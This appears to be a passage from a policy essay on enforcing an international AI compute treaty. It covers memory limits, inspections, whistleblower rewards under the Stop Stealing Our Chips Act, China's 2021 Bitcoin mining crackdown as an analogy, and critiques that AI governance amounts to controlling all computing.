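Rules that limit only speed leave a gap, because some chips have much more memory than others of the same speed, and a cluster of them can hold a larger model. Rahman proposes a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. This would cut the largest model one unregistered cluster could hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer would need about five times as many sites to get an equally good model, and reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50% more, or roughly $46 million.

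Rahman describes the treaty as limiting only speed, but the text published by Scher and colleagues now includes this memory limit. The burden on honest users may grow, because a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, while one with eight B200s has more than 1,280. A small company that buys one modern server would therefore have to register it and probably keep it in someone else's building.

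Inspectors who found one site could look for evidence that led them to the others. Rahman cites as a precedent the inspections that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear bases. Under the New START treaty, each side could conduct up to 18 a year until the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. But those inspectors visited sites that the other side had declared. The treaty on AI also needs inspections of undeclared sites, which are modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. That convention lets a member demand an inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, though no member did so in its first 25 years.

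### Why more sites mean more witnesses

A small, trusted team can run a single data centre in secret. Someone who uses hundreds of sites needs people to buy, install and repair equipment at all of them, and any of those people could report the project. Suppose each person who knows about it has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, with 20 people, and about 87% with 200.

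Countermeasures that force a developer to use more sites therefore also make whistleblowers more useful. The calculation somewhat overstates how useful they are, because a technician who installs a server may not know what it is for. A developer can also pick loyal staff, and a government can threaten its own. Rahman rates rewards as highly effective against private groups but not against states, mainly because a programme run by one country can't easily reach insiders in another government's project.

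An open pool, such as the one that trained Covenant-72B, recruits strangers publicly, so an official could learn about it from its website or even join it. The official would still have to work out whom to order to stop.

Congress is considering rewards for a narrower purpose, reporting illegal chip exports. The Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* describes the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would require BIS to set up a secure website for reports. If a report led to a fine, the whistleblower could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. BIS would have to begin a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and the law would protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

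The bill copies a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a briefing by the think tank IAPS, credits that programme with helping to produce more than $6 billion in penalties over ten years.

A House committee approved its version of the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025). The Senate passed its own version unanimously on 20 May, according to the official record (U.S. Senate, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2026). As of 11 June, the bill still needed a House vote, according to a law firm's article published that day (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026).

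Even if the bill becomes law, it won't reward someone who reports a secret training run on legally bought chips. Rahman wants a parallel programme to reward those reports. Rewards that depend on collected fines also give people less reason to report a company outside the jurisdiction of American courts.

The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have each made deals worth more than $100 million. Officials eventually learned about those networks, but apparently after many chips had changed hands. This suggests that financial investigators would find it harder to notice private purchases on the scale of the bigger training runs than Rahman expects.

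### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

In 2021 China tried to shut down an industry of scattered computers. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that compete for the currency's new coins. The Chinese government announced a crackdown in May, and provinces closed mines over the following weeks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, has estimated China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining power:

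| Month | China's share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% |
| April 2021, just before the crackdown | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

Mining in China probably never stopped completely. The Cambridge researchers, who estimate miners' locations from their internet addresses, think many kept working in secret and at first disguised where they were. Hashrate Index, an industry data service, still put China's share of mining at about 14% in late 2025.

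Other miners moved abroad, and by August 2021 the United States had the largest share of Bitcoin mining, at 35%. The Bitcoin network's total computing power fell by about half during the crackdown but recovered by the end of the year. The crackdown greatly reduced mining in China but only briefly reduced it worldwide. A national ban on pooled training could have the same result, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join their treaty.

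Training a model in secret would be harder than mining cryptocurrency in secret. A mining machine works alone, exchanges very little data and can earn money from its first day. If half the miners disappear, the rest carry on and earn more. A training run needs specialists, chips that exchange gigabytes of updates, and months of work before it produces a useful model. Closing half the sites might not end the run, but it would slow it down and could expose the people in charge.

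Cryptocurrency miners are in one way easier to catch than people pooling AI chips. Mining machines can do almost nothing else, so an inspector who finds a room full of them knows what they are for. AI chips have many legal uses, so the inspector would have to find out what they were running.

A treaty against dangerous AI would also need to be more complete than China's mining ban. China could be satisfied with cutting mining by half or more, but the treaty could fail because of one pool, if that pool were large enough to train the model the treaty was meant to prevent.

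### Would controlling AI mean controlling all computing?

Some critics think that rules like these start from a mistake. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) argues that "AI" is only a label for many different uses of ordinary computing, which all depend on a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. Mueller adds that the problems people blame on AI also appeared earlier, as the internet grew. On this view, controlling what AI can do would require controlling all four parts of that system, which would seriously harm free expression, competition and innovation.

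In a later article, *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025), Mueller says that governing AI would mean "total control of distributed computing". Mueller would rather regulate particular uses of machine learning, which would leave decisions to more people.

The treaty fits this description uncomfortably well. It would restrict chips, let officials see training data, allow only approved methods in large training runs and take account of the connections between machines. Scher and colleagues also concede that there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips, and that their definition of AI may be too broad, so they want to refine it to clearly exclude harmless programs such as spellcheckers.

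But a rule can cover all four parts of the system and still exempt most computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. An agreement limited to such projects wouldn't apply to someone with a laptop, a gaming computer or a small company server.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to check that countries are keeping such an agreement. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. Governments could start using whistleblowers and interviews with little preparation, but a determined country could probably get around the technical checks until researchers improve them.

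Baker and colleagues also accept that checks could expose trade secrets, hold back useful research and give too much power to whoever runs them. One of their safeguards is to exempt small users from the rules.

This answers Mueller fairly well when the rules apply to thousands of chips. It is a weaker answer for the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a developer might pass with a few dozen chips. Pluralis has already trained a smaller model on consumer graphics chips, which the treaty would count towards the same limit if their owners pooled them. A lower limit affects more ordinary computing, and if algorithms keep improving, a government will have to keep lowering its limit to prevent the same abilities. Scher and colleagues try to avoid this by restricting research, but that just controls people's work instead of their computers.

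Mueller's alternative, rules on particular uses, works when a known company offers a service such as screening job applicants or reading medical scans. Such rules are less effective against someone who trains a model in secret to commit a crime, since that person is already willing to break the law.

Kryś and colleagues think pooling changes less, and they expect export controls to remain effective, at least for the foreseeable future. Low-communication training lets people use chips in more places, but it doesn't reduce the number they need, and large companies will still have far more chips than anyone else. Rahman's figures support this view. In the 10²⁶ case, the scattered run has to do two and a half times as many operations as a data centre would, even before counting the loss from training too small a model.

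They also suggest that export controls could focus more on the speed of a chip's memory and on the equipment that connects chips inside a server. Fast memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Low-communication methods reduce traffic between sites, but the chips at each site still need fast memory and fast links to one another.
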